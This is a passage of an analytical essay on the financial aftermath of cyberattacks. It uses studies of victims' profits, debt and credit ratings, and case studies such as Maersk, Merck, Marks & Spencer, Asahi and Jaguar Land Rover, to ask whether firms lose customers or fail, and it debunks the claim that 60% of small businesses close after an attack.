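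Two quarters before the ransomware attacks became known, victims' pre-tax income was already nearly as far below the baseline as it was afterwards. The baseline quarter may have been a good one, in which case some of the later fall was a return to normal. Operating income did not dip beforehand, so it is the more trustworthy measure.

Mutallimov and colleagues had already dropped 116 incidents for lack of filings, and more companies disappeared from the data during the study. The share of victims reporting their total assets fell from 97.0% in the quarters before the attack to 90.9% from quarter 0 onwards, a fall about five percentage points larger than among comparison companies. Some of the missing companies had only missed or delayed a filing. But if even a fifth of that five-point gap came from closures, about 1% of victims closed, which is as costly on average as a permanent 1% fall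 in sales.

Operating income was still low in quarter 4, the last quarter in the data. This is evidence against a quick recovery from ransomware, but it doesn't prove that the loss is permanent.

### Beyond the first year

Two studies follow victims for longer, but both are mainly about stolen data, so they can't show what happens to ransomware victims after the first year.

In theory, a successful attack may have no lasting effect on a company. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) models a company that has already chosen how much to spend on preventing attacks. If the company has enough money and everyone already knew how likely an attack was, a successful attack is a sunk cost. The company pays for the damage and still has the same customers and the same worthwhile projects. The attack changes its future only if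 the company runs short of money or people learn something from the attack, for example that its defences were worse than they had thought.

Kamiya and colleagues matched 113 companies that had lost customers' personal financial data with 113 similar companies. They compared the three years before the attack with the three years starting with the year of the attack. The victims' sales growth was 3.2 percentage points a year lower, and in retail 5.4 points lower. The overall result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

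The victims' sales had been growing by about 8% a year, and three years of growth at 4.8% would leave them almost 9% lower than if the earlier rate had continued. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of about 1% in the victims' share prices, unless sales later caught up or the estimate is too high. When Kamiya and colleagues estimated the effect for each year separately and adjusted for size, debt and other characteristics, the slowdown was between 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points a year and no longer statistically significant.

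Tosun reports no significant effect on sales growth, but estimates a slowdown of 3.0 percentage points a year over three years, almost the same as in the other study, and 1.4 points a year over five. These estimates would leave sales about 9% below where they would otherwise have been after three years and 7% below after five, though the margin of error is larger than either gap. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both used the same database of breaches and probably share some cases.

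Neither study found that victims in general became less profitable, but Kamiya and colleagues found declines at large companies and at makers of durable goods, where profit fell by four percentage points relative to assets. The retailer Target did far worse than the average victim, with profit before interest and tax falling by $1.59 billion, or 29%, in the four quarters after its breach. The breach probably caused only part of the fall, because Target attributed only $292 million of expenses to it and was also losing money on its Canadian stores, which it closed in 2015.

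Expenses that companies label as breach costs can also leave out losses such as the revenue from customers who leave. In slides on the 2021 paper, Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared out-of-pocket costs, such as investigations and legal penalties, with the market value lost in 75 attacks. For the 21 attacks with cost figures, these costs were 6.5% of the lost value. The slides give a share of about 1% for all 75, but this in effect counts the costs of the other 54 as zero. Even 6.5% is probably too low, because the calculation includes only attacks after which the share price fell, so ordinary price fluctuations inflate the loss.

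The evidence on borrowing is firmer. Victims' debt rose by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 22% of their assets, and nearly all of the increase was long-term. Mutallimov and colleagues also found higher liabilities after breaches, although the two studies disagree about growth. Long-term debt makes a company less likely to need refinancing soon after an attack, when lenders may be nervous, but the interest payments continue for years.

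Credit ratings fell by a third of a notch on average, equivalent to one victim in three losing a notch. A notch is the difference between, say, A and A−. In the year-by-year estimates, which adjust for debt and profitability, the gap widened from 0.3 of a notch in the year of the attack to 0.5 and then to 0.75. This is the clearest sign in these studies of damage that grows with time, although about 40% of the observations had no rating. Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, reports that the rating agency Moody's considers the usual effect of cyberattacks on credit quality to be small, but sees a growing risk as attacks become more severe. A third of a notch is arguably small, but if a company with the lowest investment-grade rating lost a full notch, its debt would be off limits to some investors.

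### Research spending as a hidden loss

Companies can also damage their future by cutting the wrong spending. Tosun found that victims spent less on research and development after a breach, by 0.4% of their assets a year over three years and 0.3% over five. Both results are significant only at the 10% level. Victims were also about six percentage points less likely to pay any dividend over five years, equivalent to about four of the study's 58 victims stopping. Unlike cutting good research, cutting a dividend does not in itself destroy value, because the company keeps the cash and the shareholders own the company.

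Other studies did not find a fall in research spending. Kamiya and colleagues found no change over three years. Mutallimov and colleagues found that it rose by 12% to 14% in the first three quarters after a breach, and did not change significantly after ransomware. Tosun measures research as a share of assets, which could explain part of the decline in that study. If a victim borrows money and buys assets, the share falls even if research spending stays the same. In Kamiya and colleagues' sample, research averaged 2.1% of victims' assets. If assets grew by 7%, as they did after the breaches in the 2026 study, that share would fall by 0.14 percentage points, between a third and a half of the decline that Tosun found.

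Even if the cut in research spending is real, it would have to be much larger, or the abandoned research unusually valuable, to be the main cost of an attack. A company with sales and assets of 100 each that spends 0.3 less on research each year for five years saves about 1.2 in present value at an 8% discount rate. If the research would have brought in profits worth twice its cost, the company forgoes 2.4, a net loss of 1.2. That is about half the profit lost in the four-week stoppage.

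Damage from cutting research would also be very hard to see in company accounts. US companies generally deduct research spending from profit straight away, so a cut raises reported profits for the next few years, while the lost sales from products that were never developed might not show up until much later. Some damage of this kind could therefore have occurred even though Tosun found that profitability held up for five years.

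Boards may also become more cautious, which would not show up in research spending. Kamiya and colleagues found that victims' boards were 19 percentage points more likely to take explicit charge of company-wide risk. These boards also moved chief executives' pay away from stock options, which reward success without penalising failure to the same extent, and towards restricted shares, which lose value when the share price falls. This is an improvement if the company had been taking foolish risks. Otherwise, its managers will now turn down some worthwhile projects, and a comparison of accounts over three or five years is unlikely to detect the difference.

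## Whether large companies keep their customers and market share

The delayed fall in ransomware victims' profits could mean that customers had left for good or had only postponed their orders. Market share, a company's portion of all sales in its market, helps to distinguish the two, because a slump that hits every seller equally doesn't change it.

### How an outage becomes a permanent loss

An outage costs a company a customer for good only if the customer needs to buy during the outage, a rival has the stock or capacity to step in, and the customer then stays with the rival. The share of customers lost is the product of three fractions:

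Share lost = b × r × s

Here b is the fraction of customers who need to buy during the outage, r is the fraction of those customers who buy from a rival instead, and s is the fraction of switchers who stay with the rival. Suppose half the customers need to buy and 60% of them buy from a rival, which is 30% of all customers. If 20% of those switchers stay with the rival, the company loses 6% of its customers.

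That is a large loss compared with the stoppage itself. If all customers spend the same, a firm with sales of 100 a year loses 6 in sales every year, which has a present value of 75 at a discount rate of 8%. The four-week stoppage costs only 7.7. But customers who left can come back. If a fraction d of the missing customers returns each year, the present value of the lost sales is 6/(0.08 + d), which is about 21 if a fifth return each year and about 10 if half do. A count of lost customers three months after an attack is therefore a poor guide to the eventual cost.

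The number of customers who need to buy during an outage depends on how long it lasts and how often people buy the product. Nearly every beer drinker buys beer within five weeks. If drivers replace their cars every five years, only about 2% of them would be due to buy in that time, and most of those could wait.

Switching costs discourage customers from leaving a company, and from returning once they have left. A hospital whose surgeons have trained on one company's instruments is unlikely to switch over a short outage, but if it does switch and retrains them, it is unlikely to return. The worst case for the attacked company is an outage just long enough to make such customers switch.

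### Maersk and Merck after NotPetya

NotPetya, malware that destroys data, spread around the world from Ukraine on 27 June 2017. The destruction took hours at most, but the whole attack took longer because the attackers had planted a back door in a Ukrainian accounting program weeks earlier.

At Maersk, the Danish shipping group, the attack briefly stopped electronic bookings and disrupted 17 port terminals. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* puts the company's loss at $300 million. Maersk's chairman later said staff had rebuilt the computer network in ten days.

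Maersk's *Annual Report 2017* (2018) announced that revenue had grown by 13%, but this is poor evidence that the company fully recovered from NotPetya, because most of the growth came from higher prices. FreightWaves, a logistics news service, reports that the container line's average freight rate rose by 11.7% while the volume it carried rose by only 3%. The UN estimates that world container trade grew by about 6% in 2017, so Maersk lost share by volume in the year of the attack. NotPetya probably caused some of that loss, but Maersk also blamed operational problems at a few of its hubs.

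It is hard to tell whether Maersk won the share back, because at the end of 2017 it bought a competitor, Hamburg Süd, which added to its market share whether or not its old customers returned. Together the two companies had about 19% of the world's container capacity, according to DredgeWire.

The attack temporarily stopped production at Merck, the US drug company. RAPS, a professional association for specialists in drug regulation, reported that the attack cost Merck about $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in expenses in the third quarter, with similar amounts expected in the fourth. Merck put its lost sales for the whole of 2017 at $260 million, or 0.6% of its revenue. The total cost was higher, and Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

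Merck's customers mostly couldn't switch to another supplier, because patents protected many of its drugs. Merck could also draw on a US government stockpile. It borrowed about $240 million worth of its vaccine Gardasil 9 when supplies ran short, partly because of the shutdown and partly because demand was unexpectedly high. According to the annual sales figures in Merck's *2017 FORM 10-K*, Gardasil sales rose 6% from 2016 to 2017. Merck's total sales rose 0.8% in 2017, and it reported sales 6% higher in the first quarter of 2018 than a year earlier.

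Sales of Merck's cholesterol drugs Zetia and Vytorin fell by $1.6 billion in 2017, after Zetia had lost its US patent protection and customers could switch to cheap copies. That was six times the sales Merck lost to NotPetya. Growth in sales of its cancer drug Keytruda more than made up for both losses, so a lasting 1% loss from the attack could not have been detected in Merck's total sales.

### Marks & Spencer

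Marks & Spencer's chairman told a parliamentary committee that the intruders got into its systems on 17 April 2025, although press reports at the time dated the break-in to February. According to Retail Insight Network, the company paused online clothing sales from late April to early June. Its shops stayed open, but staff had to allocate food to them by hand, which led to waste and markdowns.

Marks & Spencer's adjusted profit before tax fell from £413.1 million to £184.1 million in the half-year that included the attack, according to its *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025*. The lower figure includes £100 million from insurers, so without insurance the fall would have been about £329 million. Adjusted profit also excludes the £131.3 million the company spent dealing with the incident over the full year.

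Food customers came back quickly. Marks & Spencer's *PRELIMINARY RESULTS FOR THE 52 WEEKS ENDED 28 MARCH 2026* (2026) show that food sales rose 7% over the year of the attack and market share rose 0.17 percentage points to 4.1%. People buy food every week and can get it at any supermarket, so many shoppers who found gaps on the shelves must have bought elsewhere, but evidently few of them stayed away.

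Clothing, home and beauty recovered more slowly. Sales fell by 16.4% in the first half and grew by 0.2% in the second, compared with the same months before the attack. The division lost market share over the year, though its customer numbers were growing again by the second half. Its annual operating profit fell from £478.0 million to £213.4 million, which the company attributes mainly to clearing unsold seasonal stock at a discount, mostly in the second half.

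The unsold stock may help to explain why ransomware victims' operating profits are often lowest three or four quarters after an attack. A retailer that can't sell its summer clothes in May doesn't take the full loss until it marks them down months later, by which time sales look normal. A manufacturer with spoiled materials or late deliveries could have a similar delay. These late losses are still one-offs, though in the accounts they can look like the start of a slow decline.

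Marks & Spencer's profit for the half-year to September 2026 was only 2.4% below the £413.1 million of two years earlier (Crux, 2026, *Marks & Spencer bounces back from cyber strike by doubling H1 profits*), although a growing firm would have passed its old level by then. In a May 2026 analyst's note, *Marks & Spencer Earnings*, Morningstar judged the effects of the attack temporary and left its medium-term forecasts unchanged.

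### Asahi and its rivals

Asahi, which sells about 40% of Japan's beer, is a better test of whether customers switch, because its competitors publish monthly sales figures and beer drinkers can easily change brands.

Asahi Group Holdings (2026) published an unusually detailed timeline of the ransomware attack it suffered. Intruders entered through network equipment at one of the group's sites about ten days before the outage. They exploited weak passwords to take over administrator accounts and explored the servers, mainly outside working hours. The ransomware then ran on many machines at once on 29 September 2025. Staff noticed the failure at about 7 a.m. and cut off the network at about 11 a.m. The visible part of the attack took a few hours, but with the ten days of scouting it was too long to count as a short-window attack.

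The outage was far longer than either, and Asahi took orders by hand for nine weeks. Electronic ordering for beer resumed on 3 December and delivery times returned to normal in February 2026, according to Asahi Group Holdings's report on preventing a recurrence (2026). *Lessons from ¥40 Billion of Cyber Damage* (Ikuta, 2026), an interview in the Japanese business magazine *Toyo Keizai*, puts the damage at ¥40 billion, roughly $250 million.

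Competitors took sales from Asahi at once. In October 2025 Kirin's beer sales rose by as much as 19% and Sapporo's by 13%, while Asahi's fell by a little under 10%, according to Claims Journal (2025). Asahi limited its loss by concentrating on its main beer, Super Dry. The trade publication Just Drinks understood that Asahi was shipping only about a tenth of its usual range of beer products, but those products brought in more than 90% of the previous October's beer sales.

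Asahi's sales of beer and cheaper beer-like drinks were 19% lower in November than a year earlier, 16% lower in December and 11% lower in January, according to Jiji Press' *Asahi's Beer, Quasi-Beer Sales Fall 11 Pct in Jan* (2026). Kirin's sales rose by 8% in January.

Other brewers picked up only part of the sales Asahi lost. In December Asahi's volume fell by over 20%, while its three main rivals together sold only 2% more, according to E-malt's *Japan* (2026). Asahi had 40% of the market, so its fall removed about 8% of the market's volume, and a 2% rise across the other 60% replaced about 1.2%. If the market would have shrunk by 3% anyway, the rivals gained more from Asahi than the 2% rise shows, but still less than half of what it lost. The remaining drinkers may have bought something other than beer, or shops and wholesalers may have run down their stocks.

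Asahi seemed most at risk of permanently losing business in bars. The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025) reports that Kirin, Suntory and Sapporo were replacing Asahi's beer dispensers and branded glasses, which would make it harder for a bar to switch back. This raises s in the formula. However, one restaurant manager in Tokyo had switched only briefly and returned to Super Dry when it was available again.

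Sales in the first half of 2026 suggest that most customers returned. Jiji Press' *Japan Jan.-June Beer, Quasi-Beer Sales Down for 4th Year in Row* (2026) reports that Asahi's sales fell 1% by value and Kirin's fell 2%. These figures are comparisons with the first half of 2025, before the attack, so Asahi's low sales at the end of 2025 do not distort them. They include Asahi's bad January, and if January normally brings in about an eighth of the half-year's sales, Asahi's sales from February to June were slightly higher than a year earlier.

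Asahi's sales were down 19% at the worst point. If rivals had gained all of those lost sales and kept 20% of them, as in the worked example, Asahi would still have been selling almost 4% less in the spring of 2026. There is no sign of such a loss, at least relative to Kirin.

It is less clear whether Asahi has kept its share against the two smaller brewers, Suntory and Sapporo. The four brewers' combined sales fell by 3% by volume, but Suntory's fell by only 1% and Sapporo's were level, so combined sales at Asahi and Kirin must have fallen by more than 3%. Some drinkers have moved to Suntory and Sapporo. The attack does not obviously explain this, because Kirin, which had gained most from it at first, was losing share too.

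A year after the attack, there were still signs of damage in shops. *Behind Champion Asahi's Dependence on Super Dry* (Ikuta, 2026) refers to shelf space that Asahi lost because of the attack. Shops may have restocked Super Dry but not some of the slower-selling products that Asahi had stopped shipping, which would be a real but limited loss. Even so, in July *Why Can Asahi Aim for Record Profit after a Cyberattack?* (Ikuta, 2026) described the company as aiming for its highest profit ever.

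Asahi's later sales figures will be harder to interpret because Japan cut its tax on beer in October 2026. The cut raised beer sales by 20% that month (*Tax Cut Boosts Beer Sales in Japan by 20 Pct in Oct*, 2026). Asahi depends heavily on ordinary beer, so it would have gained from the cut even if it had not recovered from the attack. Its sales in October 2025 were also unusually low because of the attack, so they exaggerate year-on-year growth.

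### Jaguar Land Rover

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) looks like the clearest case of lasting damage, until one looks at the year before the attack.

JLR (2025) announced the attack on 2 September 2025 and shut down all its systems worldwide. Factories began to restart on 8 October, about five weeks later, and production was back to normal by mid-November. JLR's results do not include the date the intruders got in, so the attack window is unknown. The company recorded £196 million of direct costs in the quarter. Its profit before tax and exceptional items swung from £398 million a year earlier to a loss of £485 million, partly because of US tariffs.

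*JLR's Q2 results reveal recovery from costly cyber attack continues* (Hodgson, 2026) puts JLR's lost production at £1.9 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the severity of cyber attacks, had published the same figure as an estimate of the cost to the whole UK economy, including suppliers and dealers, so JLR's own loss was probably much smaller.

In the quarter of the attack, dealers kept up some sales by selling cars they already had in stock. JLR (2025) reported a 24.2% fall in wholesales, its deliveries to dealers, but only a 17.1% fall in retail sales to drivers. Retail sales then fell further as the stocks ran out. The table compares retail sales with those in the same months a year earlier, before the attack. The figures come from JLR (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 and from the company's later statements for January to March and April to June 2026.

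| Retail sales, change on a year earlier | Oct–Dec 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −13.3% | −2.9% | −1.8% |
| Europe | −26.9% | −6.4% | −11.4% |
| North America | −37.7% | −13.8% | −13.1% |
| China | −18.4% | −34.6% | −23.9% |
| All markets | −25.1% | −14.3% | −15.3% |

The attack does not appear to have driven buyers away for good. In Britain, where it received the most publicity, sales were almost back to normal within two quarters. In China, sales were further down after the factories reopened than before, so something else must have been reducing demand there.

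JLR was also withdrawing its old Jaguar models before launching new electric ones, which had a large effect on sales. Production of all five discontinued models listed in JLR (2025) had ended by December 2024, well before the attack. In January to March 2026, total deliveries to dealers were 14.5% lower than a year before, but the Range Rover, Range Rover Sport and Defender had risen from 66.3% of deliveries to 77.1%. Deliveries of these three models fell by less than 1%, from about 73,900 to about 73,500, so almost the whole decline was in the company's other models.

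This comparison may make JLR look slightly stronger than it was, because dealers were restocking empty showrooms and the company was prioritising its most profitable cars. In the next quarter, deliveries of the same three models were about 5% down. JLR (2026) attributes that quarter's lower volumes to a fire at a major supplier, the conflict in the Middle East and the end of the old Jaguars.

JLR's revenue was also falling before the attack. The company's figures imply that it fell 8%, from about £7.2 billion in April to June 2024 to £6.6 billion in the same months of 2025. Profit roughly halved over the same period. In July to September 2026, revenue was £5.9 billion. Yan (2026) reports that this was 20.3% more than in the quarter of the attack, but it was still 9% less than the £6.5 billion that JLR (2024) reported for the same quarter of 2024.

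JLR's revenue was higher than the roughly £5.5 billion it would have reached by falling 8% a year from its 2024 level. But sales might well have stabilised without the attack, because a company can withdraw its old models only once, and revenue is still below where it would be had it stayed flat from mid-2025. The business is weaker than it was in 2024. Free Press Journal's *Tata Motors PV Shares Slide Over 9% After ₹5,531 Crore Q2 Loss* (2026) reports a profit of only £6 million before tax and exceptional items in the latest quarter, and a forecast for annual revenue cut to £25 billion. The attack used up cash and delayed sales at a bad time, but I see little in these figures to suggest that it caused most of the weakness.

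### Stryker

It is too early to judge whether Stryker, a US maker of surgical implants and hospital equipment, has kept its customers and market share after a reported wiper attack in 2026. Less than a year has passed, so there is no full year of results to compare with the year before.

Stryker's market is very different from the beer market. A hospital with operations scheduled for next week can't wait for an implant, so b may be high. But surgeons need instruments and training that match the implant, which keeps r low in a short outage and would make s high in a long one. If Stryker did lose hospitals, the loss should persist, so its share of implant sales in 2027 and 2028 will be more informative than its total revenue in the months after the attack.

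### A ten-minute fire and a twenty-second earthquake

People often cite two physical disasters as examples of short shocks with permanent effects. On 17 March 2000, lightning started a fire at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The fire lasted about ten minutes, but smoke and water contaminated the clean rooms and disrupted production for weeks. The plant supplied chips to the rival mobile phone makers Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden.

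Nokia quickly pressed Philips to use its other factories and found alternative suppliers. Ericsson reacted more slowly, had no second source for some of the chips, and lost about $400 million in sales. In the usual account, its share of the phone market then fell from 12% to 9% while Nokia's rose from 27% to 30%, and in 2001 Ericsson merged its phone business into a joint venture with Sony.

The fire probably brought forward the end of Ericsson's phone business, which was already weak. The conditions for a permanent loss were all present, since huge numbers of people in a fast-growing market were buying phones during the shortage, many for the first time, and Nokia had phones to sell them. But market estimates from the time put Ericsson's share at about 15% in 1998 and between 10% and 12% in 1999, so it had lost at least as much share in the year before the fire as it did afterwards. Its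 phone division lost about $1.7 billion in 2000. Even if the $400 million in missing sales had all been profit, the fire would explain less than a quarter of that loss. Ericsson also blamed a poor range of products and problems with marketing.

The port of Kobe, in Japan, is a stronger candidate for a permanent loss of market share. It was the world's sixth-busiest container port in 1994. The earthquake of 17 January 1995 shook the city for about twenty seconds and put nearly all the container berths out of use, and repairs took two years. By 1997 Kobe had dropped to about seventeenth place. It did not pass its 1994 volume until 2017, when the world's ports were handling more than five times as many containers as in 1994.

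Much of the lost traffic was transhipment, in which containers move from one ship to another on the way to a third country. A shipping line can do this at any large port in the region. Busan in South Korea was cheaper and expanding, and once the lines rearranged their routes around it and other Asian ports, they had little reason to change back. Cargo for factories and shops near Kobe was much harder to reroute.

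Here too, some of the decline would have happened anyway. Kobe ranked fourth in the world in 1980 and was already slipping before the earthquake as other Asian ports grew. Yokohama, which the earthquake did not damage, also fell a long way down the rankings in the following decades. The fall in Kobe's rank overstates the earthquake's effect. But the decline before 1995 was gradual, and a sudden drop of about eleven places in three years is hard to explain without the earthquake. Busan would probably have taken much of the transhipment eventually, in which case the earthquake made Kobe lose that traffic years earlier.

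### How far to trust these cases

None of the large companies that kept their customers stopped serving them completely. Marks & Spencer's shops stayed open, JLR's dealers had cars in stock, Merck could borrow vaccines, and Asahi took beer orders by hand, so fewer customers had to try a rival. Buyers also had reasons to come back, such as a favourite beer or a patented drug. Ericsson and Kobe, by contrast, were already losing ground to competitors that many customers had reason to prefer, and customers who switch in such a market are likely to stay with the competitor.

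This pattern fits the formula, but the cases are not a representative sample. The cyberattacks are famous because they were severe and the companies were well known, and people chose Ericsson and Kobe as examples because neither recovered its position. Chip-plant fires and port damage that caused no lasting change do not appear in management textbooks.

There are also very few of these cases. Suppose we generously count Maersk, Merck, Marks & Spencer, JLR and Asahi as five recoveries out of five, and treat them as a random sample of large victims. If 45% of such companies suffered a lasting loss, five recoveries in a row would happen 5% of the time. So these cases show that a large company can have an outage of several weeks without its market share collapsing, but not that lasting losses are rare.

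These cases are even weaker evidence against small permanent losses, which can cost more than the outage. Asahi's monthly sales moved by far more than 1% for other reasons, and Maersk's and JLR's markets were changing too fast for anyone to notice a lasting loss of 1%. To detect a loss that small, researchers would need several years of market-share data for many victims and for similar companies that were not attacked.

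## Which organisations fail, and why

Marks & Spencer and Asahi could afford to lose weeks of sales, but many smaller organisations can't. Still, nobody has found any research behind security companies' frequent warning that 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack.

### Two statistics without a study behind them

People usually credit the 60% claim to the National Cyber Security Alliance, a US non-profit that promotes online safety. In its *National Cyber Security Alliance Statement Regarding Incorrect Small Business Statistic*, the organisation called it a third-party statistic from 2011. The figure did not come from the organisation's own research, and it could not verify the original source. It had found the claim in an outdated infographic on its website and removed it.

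Other people had already relied on that infographic. *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die*, an article in MSP Success, a trade publication for IT contractors, describes a 2015 speech in which a commissioner of the SEC, the US markets regulator, used a version of the claim. According to a footnote, the commissioner had taken the number from testimony to Congress that gave no source, and it seemed to come from an Alliance infographic. Gross (2018), writing on an IBM blog, credited the figure to Switchfast Technologies, an IT company.

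A similar claim about physical disasters is that 40% of businesses never reopen and another 25% fail within a year. Writers usually credit it to FEMA, the US disaster agency. FEMA did publish it, and has also given a range of 40% to 60% for small businesses, but didn't identify a study that anyone could check. The claim also leaves "disaster" undefined. In 2020 every US state was under a major disaster declaration because of Covid-19, and far fewer than 40% of businesses closed for good. Government aid kept many of them open, so the pandemic doesn't show how many would survive a flood. The figure may be about right for shops that lose their whole building, but it can't be right for disasters in general.

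Surveys of managers are not much help either. Databarracks' *Businesses are expecting catastrophic cyber incidents* (2026) found that 65% of organisations thought a serious cyberattack could threaten their survival, but this measures fear rather than how many fail. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Breaches Are Increasing Business Insolvency Risks* (2025), the insurer Hiscox reported in 2022 that one in five businesses surveyed said an attack had almost made them insolvent, but only businesses that had survived could answer. Databarracks and Hiscox also sell protection against the attacks they asked about.

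### Thirty-five closures in 25 years

Adrian Sanabria, a security researcher, has spent nearly a decade looking for companies that closed after a breach, and keeps a list called "Destroyed by Breach". The speakers' page of BSides Las Vegas (2026), a hacker conference, put the total at 33, and it had reached 35 by the time Sanabria spoke there in August 2026. MSP Success describes the companies as businesses that appear to have closed primarily because of a cybersecurity incident, over a 25-year period. *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (Whittaker, 2026) notes that some were not attacked and closed because they had exposed data by accident.

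Rankiteo's *Knights of Old*, an apparently machine-written summary of the talk, has the most detail on the organisations that failed. Most had nine or fewer staff and shut down within a fortnight. None employed 1,000 people or took in $100 million a year, and all those that failed before 2018 had fewer than 100 employees. Ransomware then increased the danger, though the rate of such closures has since fallen.

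The upper limit on size is probably more reliable than the total, because the collapse of a company with 5,000 staff makes the news and the closure of a five-person company may not. But the limit depends on what counts as going out of business. Travelex, a British currency-exchange company with several thousand staff, lost its systems to ransomware at the end of 2019. It went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in August 2020, after Covid-19 had stopped most travel. Its lenders took it over, and more than 1,300 people in Britain lost their jobs. Although Travelex lost its independence, it kept trading, and the pandemic was an obvious second cause, so it is reasonable to leave it off a list of companies destroyed by breaches.

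Sanabria could have missed some small closures. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, as quoted by Rankiteo, counted 7,152 confirmed breaches at small and medium-sized businesses in the year to October 2025. If 60% of those businesses had closed, there would have been about 4,290 closures in that year alone. The table shows what the closure rate would be if Sanabria's list contained only a fraction of the true cases.

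| Share of closures on Sanabria's list | Closures a year | As a share of 7,152 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 140 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,400 | 20% |
| 1 in 3,065 | 4,291 | 60% |

Even if Sanabria had missed 99 of every 100 closures, the total would be 3,500 in 25 years, or 140 a year, a rate of about 2%. For the 60% claim to be true, he would have to have missed more than 3,000 closures for each one he found.

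This comparison is rough because it compares an average over 25 years with the breaches of one recent year, and closures may have become more common once ransomware spread. If all 3,500 closures had happened in the past eight years, the rate would be about 6%. But Verizon counts only the breaches that it and its partners can confirm, and the true number must be higher, which would lower the rate.

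The more serious problem is that Verizon counts any confirmed exposure of data as a breach, and many breaches never interrupt the victim's work. Even if only 2% of all breaches led to closure, the rate could be 10% or 20% among small firms that can't work for a month. Neither the list nor Verizon's count can rule that out.

The comparison also ignores ordinary closures. Roughly 8% of US firms with employees close in a normal year, or about 4% in six months, so about 290 of the 7,152 businesses would have closed within six months even if the breaches had done no harm. Someone who counted closures after breaches would include those 290 and might blame hackers for all of them. Detecting an extra 140 closures would require a comparison with similar firms that had not been breached.

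Insurance data also suggest that few small victims come close to ruin. Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026) draws on a study of about 70,000 cyber insurance claims. Among small and medium-sized businesses, losses exceeded 7% of revenue, or just over three and a half weeks of sales, in about 2.5% of cases. Firms that buy cyber insurance are probably better prepared than firms that don't, so the uninsured may do worse.

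MSP Success offers similar anecdotal evidence. Its writer asked colleagues, some of whom had helped dozens of businesses recover from attacks, and none knew of a client that had closed because of one. But a business that can pay for specialist help is already more likely to survive than one that can't.

Even if only 2% of small victims closed, they would lose more on average than if every one of them stopped work for four weeks. Closing would cost a firm with sales of 100 a year 1,250 in discounted sales if it would otherwise have lasted forever, or about 575 if it already had an 8% chance of closing each year. A 2% chance of losing 575 is an expected loss of 11.5, compared with 7.7 for a four-week stoppage.

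### A race between the outage and the cash

A firm's cash runway is how long it can pay its bills with its income stopped. If the outage lasts longer than the runway, the firm runs out of money, even if it was profitable before and would be profitable again. Its funds after t weeks without income are

B(t) = K + F − R − wt + I(t)

Here K is the cash it holds, F is the credit it can still draw, R is the cost of repairs, w is the weekly costs it can't avoid, and I(t) is whatever its insurer has paid by week t. The firm fails if B(t) drops below zero before income returns. Without insurance, the runway in weeks is

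T = (K + F − R) / w

Suppose a firm has £300,000 in the bank and an unused overdraft of £100,000. An attack stops all its income for six weeks and causes damage that costs £80,000 to repair, while wages, rent and loan payments cost £80,000 a week. Its runway is (300 + 100 − 80)/80, or four weeks, so it runs out of money two weeks before its income resumes. Small changes to these figures would reverse the outcome.

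| Change to the example | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Money runs out after 4 weeks |
| Income returns after 3 weeks | Survives with £80,000 left |
| Insurer pays £250,000 in week 3 | Survives with £90,000 left |
| Insurer pays £250,000 after eight months | Money runs out after 4 weeks |
| Bank cancels the overdraft | Money runs out after less than 3 weeks |
| Firm cuts its weekly costs to £50,000 | Survives with £20,000 left |

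The formula does not include how long the attack takes. Malware that locks every computer in ten minutes is as dangerous to this firm as malware that takes ten days, if repairs take six weeks in both cases.

Most businesses also wait to be paid, so their income stops some time after an outage begins. Suppose the firm's customers normally pay £80,000 a week, four weeks after each invoice. For the first four weeks of the outage, money still comes in for earlier work, and the balance stays at £320,000. The firm then has no income for six weeks, and its money runs out at the end of week 8, two weeks after it has gone back to work. If the attack has also destroyed the billing records, the firm may not be able to collect on the old invoices, in which case the money runs out after four weeks, as before.

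Many small firms have less cash than the one in the example. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found in 2016 that the median US small business held enough cash to cover 27 days of its usual spending, and a quarter held enough for less than 13 days. With no income and no other source of money, more than half would fail in a six-week stoppage. Few firms are known to have closed after an attack, which suggests that few attacks stop all of a firm's income for that long, or that owners find money elsewhere, by putting in their savings or paying suppliers late.

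The short cash runways also fit Sanabria's finding that most of the companies on the list closed within two weeks. But a lack of cash can't be the whole explanation, because some firms had lost data or trust that money would not have restored.

### Weak companies and late money

Knights of Old, a haulage firm founded in 1865, was the best-known part of the British group KNP Logistics. Ransomware hit the group in June 2023, and it went into administration that September. About 730 people lost their jobs. Rankiteo reports that the company was already in financial difficulty, could not recover its accounting files, and had a £1 million cyber insurance policy that paid out eight months too late.

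The late payment may have mattered less than it seems. Rankiteo puts the workforce at 750. At around £650 a week each, wages would come to nearly £500,000 a week, so £1 million would have covered about two weeks of pay, before fuel and lorries. Losing the accounts was probably worse, because KNP needed new money, and lenders and investors want to see a company's books first. The administrators said that the attack had prevented the group from securing urgent investment, which might have helped pay the costs the attack had added.

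The US units of Stoli, the vodka maker, had a similar problem. An attack in August 2024 disabled some of their accounting functions, and in late November they filed for Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a company keep trading while it renegotiates its debts. Bloomberg Government reports that the attack had made it hard for the company to give its lenders the reports they required. Stoli also had other troubles, including the Russian authorities' seizure of the group's last distilleries in Russia in July 2024.

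Petersen Health Care, a US nursing-home operator, got its systems running again after a ransomware attack in October 2023, but filed for bankruptcy the following March. It had lost billing records, and told the court that this had caused "incredible difficulty and delay" in collecting what customers owed it. An attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, then slowed Petersen's income further. Petersen's homes had kept looking after residents, so anyone looking only at the outage would have thought the danger had passed.

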